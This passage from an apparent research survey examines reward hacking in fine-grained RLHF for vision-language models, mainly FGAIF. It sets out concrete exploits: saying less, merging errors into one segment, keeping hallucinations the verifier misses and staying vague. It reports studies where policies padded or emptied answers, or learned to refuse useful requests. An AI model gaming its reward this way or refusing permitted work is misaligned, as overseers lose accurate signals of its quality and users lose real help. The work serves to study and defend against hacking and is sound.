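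A policy may also learn little about looking at images if it can earn the reward without doing so. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained some policies without any images, on rewards for correct answers, and then tested them on benchmarks with images. The 3-billion-parameter model still made about half of the improvement that came from training with real images, and the 7-billion-parameter model made nearly four fifths. In scenes designed so that only the image could reveal the answer, training on blank grey pictures produced almost none of the improvement that real images did. Adding a caption that gave away the answer cut that improvement by nearly two thirds.

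### Four ways to exploit FGAIF's reward

FGAIF's formula leaves openings even when the reward models make no mistakes. In the table below, the photograph shows only a cat on a red couch next to a remote control. All the weights are 1, segments end at commas, and the reward models reproduce the correct labels exactly. The preprint doesn't say what label 2, for a segment with no facts of a given type, does to the reward, so the table includes two possibilities:

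| Response | Reward if label 2 costs nothing | Reward if label 2 counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No text at all | 0 | 0 |
| The scene looks cosy. | 0 | −6 |
| There is a cat. | 0 | −4 |
| A cat is lying on a red couch. | 0 | 0 |
| A cat is lying on a blue couch. | −1 | −1 |
| There is a television and a lamp. | −1 | −5 |
| There is a television, and there is a lamp. | −2 | −10 |

In the middle column, a full and correct description gets a reward of zero, the same as an empty response. When responses tie at zero, only the KL penalty and the reward models' small errors determine which becomes more common.

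**Saying less.** Suppose the reward model flags a claim with probability $q$, a flag costs $w$, and an accepted claim earns $b$. Making the claim pays off only if

$$(1-q)\,b>q\,w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{b}{b+w}$$

Fine-Grained RLHF gives +1 for each unflagged segment and −1 for each flagged one, so adding a claim raises the expected reward if the chance of a flag is below one half. In FGAIF, the reward $b$ for an unflagged segment is zero, so adding a claim lowers the expected reward unless the chance of a flag is zero, in which case the expected reward stays the same.

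Nobody has shown that FGAIF's policy learned to say less. Jing and Du don't report how long its descriptions were before reinforcement learning, and its LLaVA-Bench ratings suggest that any loss of content was small. Researchers have observed the effect directly on text, where BALTO's penalties-only version made fewer claims than its balanced version.

**Packing errors together.** Each type of hallucination counts at most once per segment. The penalty for an invented television and an invented lamp is 2 points if they are in separate segments but 1 if they are in the same segment. A policy could halve the penalty by dropping the comma that separates the two segments, without removing either error.

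Lumping uncertain claims into one segment also lowers the expected penalty. Suppose each segment containing an error incurs a penalty of 1, and each of four objects has an independent 20% chance of being false. The expected penalty is $1-0.8^4$, or 0.59, if all four are in one segment, and 0.8 if they are in separate segments. This effect follows from the formula, but no published experiment has tested whether policies exploit it. A simple test would be to count the atomic facts per segment before and after training.

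If the reward models have learned from LLaVA 1.5 to accept an invented fork, a response loses no points for the fork but loses one for an invented lamp. Training removes the lamps and leaves the forks, so the remaining hallucinations are the ones the verifier can't detect. The formula doesn't reward an accepted falsehood more than a true statement, so training doesn't push the policy to invent forks where it would otherwise have described the image correctly.

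POPE's adversarial questions provide a rough check. These are the rates at which each 7-billion-parameter model accepted absent objects, calculated from Jing and Du's accuracies and shares of "yes" answers:

| Absent objects | LLaVA-RLHF | FGAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 9% |
| Popular | 9% | 14% |
| Adversarial | 13% | 21% |

FGAIF's rate is 1.6 to 1.9 times LLaVA-RLHF's in every row, and the ratio is no higher for adversarial objects. This looks like a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than a special weakness for objects that usually occur together. The check is indirect because POPE consists of questions, not requests for descriptions. This route is still a prediction for FGAIF, but Sun and colleagues observed something close to it when their first reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations.

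A policy can avoid penalties by being vague. If label 2 carries no penalty, "The scene looks cosy" is as good for the policy as an accurate description, and less risky. "There is some furniture" is nearly as safe, because it states a fact that is hard to get wrong.

If label 2 counts as 2, the incentive reverses and the results are worse. "There is a cat" earns −4 because it has no attribute or relation, while "A cat is lying on a blue couch" earns −1. The policy would earn more by inventing a colour than by leaving it out. This reading is unlikely because FGAIF's FaithScore improved during training.

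The FGAIF preprint does not measure vagueness. The closest observations are in M-HalDetect, where the two-class reward model favoured descriptions with more interpretation, and descriptions became slightly more generic after fine-grained DPO.

### Does a dense reward leave more to exploit?

Researchers disagree about whether frequent scores make reward hacking easier or harder. One view is that a single score for the whole response lets a policy earn credit for words unrelated to the response's quality, and that localised feedback prevents this. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2025) supports this view with experiments on text.

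One reward model writes text instead of outputting a number. It learns from preference pairs to turn the rejected response into the preferred one and to repeat the preferred response unchanged. During reinforcement learning, it rewrites the policy's response, and each token of the original gets +1 until the two versions first differ. After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point, and 0 otherwise.

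Zhou and colleagues trained policies with these token scores, with the sum of the same scores given as one reward, and with an ordinary reward model. The first two differ only in whether the reward is dense, so comparing them tests density. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Summary length | Utility on safety prompts | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 146.7 | −2.65 | 0.50 |
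| Ordinary reward model | 164.1 | −12.23 | 0.60 |
| New reward model, one summed score | 144.2 | −8.22 | 0.64 |
| New reward model, token scores | 145.0 | −4.03 | 0.81 |

In the summarisation data, 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones, and training with the ordinary reward model made the policy write longer summaries. The new reward model stopped this even when its scores were summed into one, so the improvement didn't come from dense rewards.

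On the safety prompts, denser rewards did seem to help. With the ordinary reward model, the policy learned to refuse requests, which was safe but useless. The summed score only partly prevented this, while token scores preserved most of the policy's usefulness. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But the usefulness scores come from another reward model and have standard deviations of about 3. On MT Bench, a broader test of usefulness, the larger model performed practically the same with the summed score (5.49) as with token scores (5.51).

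The opposing view is that every additional score gives the policy something else to exploit. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning sums these scores, so a policy can raise its total by adding steps that score well. The policy in the study learned to write introductory "thinking" steps and stopped solving the problem.

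Their method, PURE, values a response by its worst step. It replaces each step's reward $r_i$ with

$$r_i^*=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-r_j/T)}\,r_i$$

where a small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5. Their sum is 0.9, and another step at 0.8 would raise it to 1.7. With $T=0.1$, the transformed rewards add up to about −0.5 with or without the extra step.

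With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. PURE remained stable for more than 200 steps and improved on the starting model, but at step 270 its policy also began to hack the reward, writing replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. FGAIF's reward models also score each segment from the preceding text, so they can't penalise a description for ending too early.

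In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues test two ways of combining dense rewards. Both versions score every reasoning step, so the experiment doesn't test whether to use dense rewards, and they don't conclude that dense rewards are a mistake. On one test, policies trained with PURE's process rewards reached the same accuracy as policies rewarded only for the final answer, in about 30% of the training steps.

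The two sets of results are compatible because where rewards are placed is a separate matter from how they add up. Zhou and colleagues found that placing rewards on particular tokens helped, while Cheng and colleagues found that using totals was harmful when a policy could raise them by adding steps. Dense rewards don't have to create that problem. Wu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence toxicity rewards avoided it because they ranked finished responses in the same order as a single score.

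FGAIF's total reward can't rise with extra segments either, because no segment scores above zero, but it can rise when the policy removes segments. PURE's solution of counting only the worst step would not suit FGAIF. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, but the errors in a description are largely separate. If only the worst segment counted, a policy that had already hallucinated a television would receive no further penalty for hallucinating a lamp.

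### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is most reliable. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it only had the effect of early stopping. At any distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

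Viswanathan and colleagues also compared two penalty strengths, one five times the other. Their starting model solved 47.2% of the MATH problems. After training on the raw scores of a reward model called GRM, it solved 39.5% with the weaker penalty and 48.5% with the stronger one. With another reward model, ArmoRM, it solved 19.1% and 20.8%. A stronger penalty can therefore limit the damage from some reward models but does little for others.

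Early stopping is hard to time because the training score doesn't show when quality has peaked. FGAIF's short run may have had the same effect as early stopping, limiting both exploitation and improvement. The preprint reports neither the KL weight nor how far the policy moved.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If the models make different mistakes, one may score a response too highly while the others do not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites earlier work in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation.

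A substitute that takes less compute is to average several runs of one reward model under dropout. Viswanathan and colleagues tested how well reward models handle equally good answers and found that this average did no better than the raw score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to doubt the approach. Averaging a reward over random dropout produces another fixed reward, which a policy can exploit in the same way.

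Randomly leaving out parts of the reward can still reduce reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies text models rewarded by a judge that uses a list of criteria. Leaving out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at random, with the same ones missing for every response in a group, reduced hacking without lowering peak scores. The argument about averages may not apply here because GRPO compares and rescales rewards within each group, so the average update differs from the update for the average reward.

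FGAIF's three reward models each detect a different type of error, so they aren't an ensemble in this sense. Training several copies of each would help with mistakes that vary between copies, but not with the verifier's systematic errors, because all the copies would learn from the same wrong labels. An ensemble for FGAIF would need labels from several unrelated verifiers.

### Paying for content and using known answers

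A reward for coverage counters the incentive to say less. It raises $b$ in the inequality above, so claims with a low enough risk become worth making. The clearest example with images is SCAPO, which made descriptions more complete without adding hallucinations. BALTO's balanced credit and Fine-Grained RLHF's completeness reward serve a similar purpose with text.

Whether the policy gains from guessing depends on the size of the reward for a correct object relative to the penalty for a false one. If they are equal, the policy gains on average from any guess with less than a 50% chance of being flagged. If the penalty is four times the reward, that chance has to be below 20%. Coverage rewards also need a list of what is in the image, which FGAIF's labelling doesn't produce.

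Cheng and colleagues added correct final answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and rewarded the policy for matching them. Training was stable when they combined these rewards with process rewards, whereas process rewards alone led to hacking at step 270. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 53.3% accuracy with the combined rewards and 48.3% with process rewards alone (the paper prints 49.3%, which doesn't match its individual scores). Nearly all of this gain came from one of the five tests. The other two models gained 2 and 3 points.

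The known answers weren't a complete safeguard. In another run, with double-strength process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates.

FGAIF could check many existence claims with little effort by having a program compare them with MSCOCO's object labels. LLaVA-RLHF's rule for correct answers already uses known answers this way for questions. Claims about attributes and relations would still depend on the verifier.

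### Retraining and independent checks

Developers can also collect new labels during training and update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ reward models in turn each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The gain over a single reward model is $\beta d\log k$. With the earlier invented values, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=7.4$, four rounds would add about 5.1 to a gold score that had fallen back to zero. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Wang and colleagues report that retraining slowed overoptimisation in later experiments with repeated human feedback, but each round helped less than the one before.

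Image captioning also provides direct evidence. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of an unchanged vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, first to score web captions above altered versions of the same captions. They then retrained it on the policy's own outputs, with labels from a verifier, which reduced hallucination by 5.1 CHAIR points. The retrained version scored lower on every reward-model benchmark, so choosing by benchmark accuracy would have favored the version that reduced hallucination less.

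FGAIF could repeat its labelling steps in the same way, since they need no human annotators. This would make the reward models agree more closely with the verifier, but it would not correct the verifier's own mistakes about what is in the photograph.

Detecting that gap requires an evaluator that was not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, the researchers scored the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. On both pairs of benchmarks, the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked. It is reasonable to stop training when the two scores start to diverge.

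An evaluator that checks only for false statements would still pass a policy that had learned to say almost nothing. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guards against this by giving its judge a reference answer and instructing it to count generic replies and needless refusals as hacking. For image descriptions, AMBER's Cover metric helps detect this problem without a judge. If FaithScore rises during a run while Cover falls, the policy has probably learned to say less. If FaithScore rises while CHAIR, which is computed from human labels, gets worse, the policy has probably learned to exploit the verifier.
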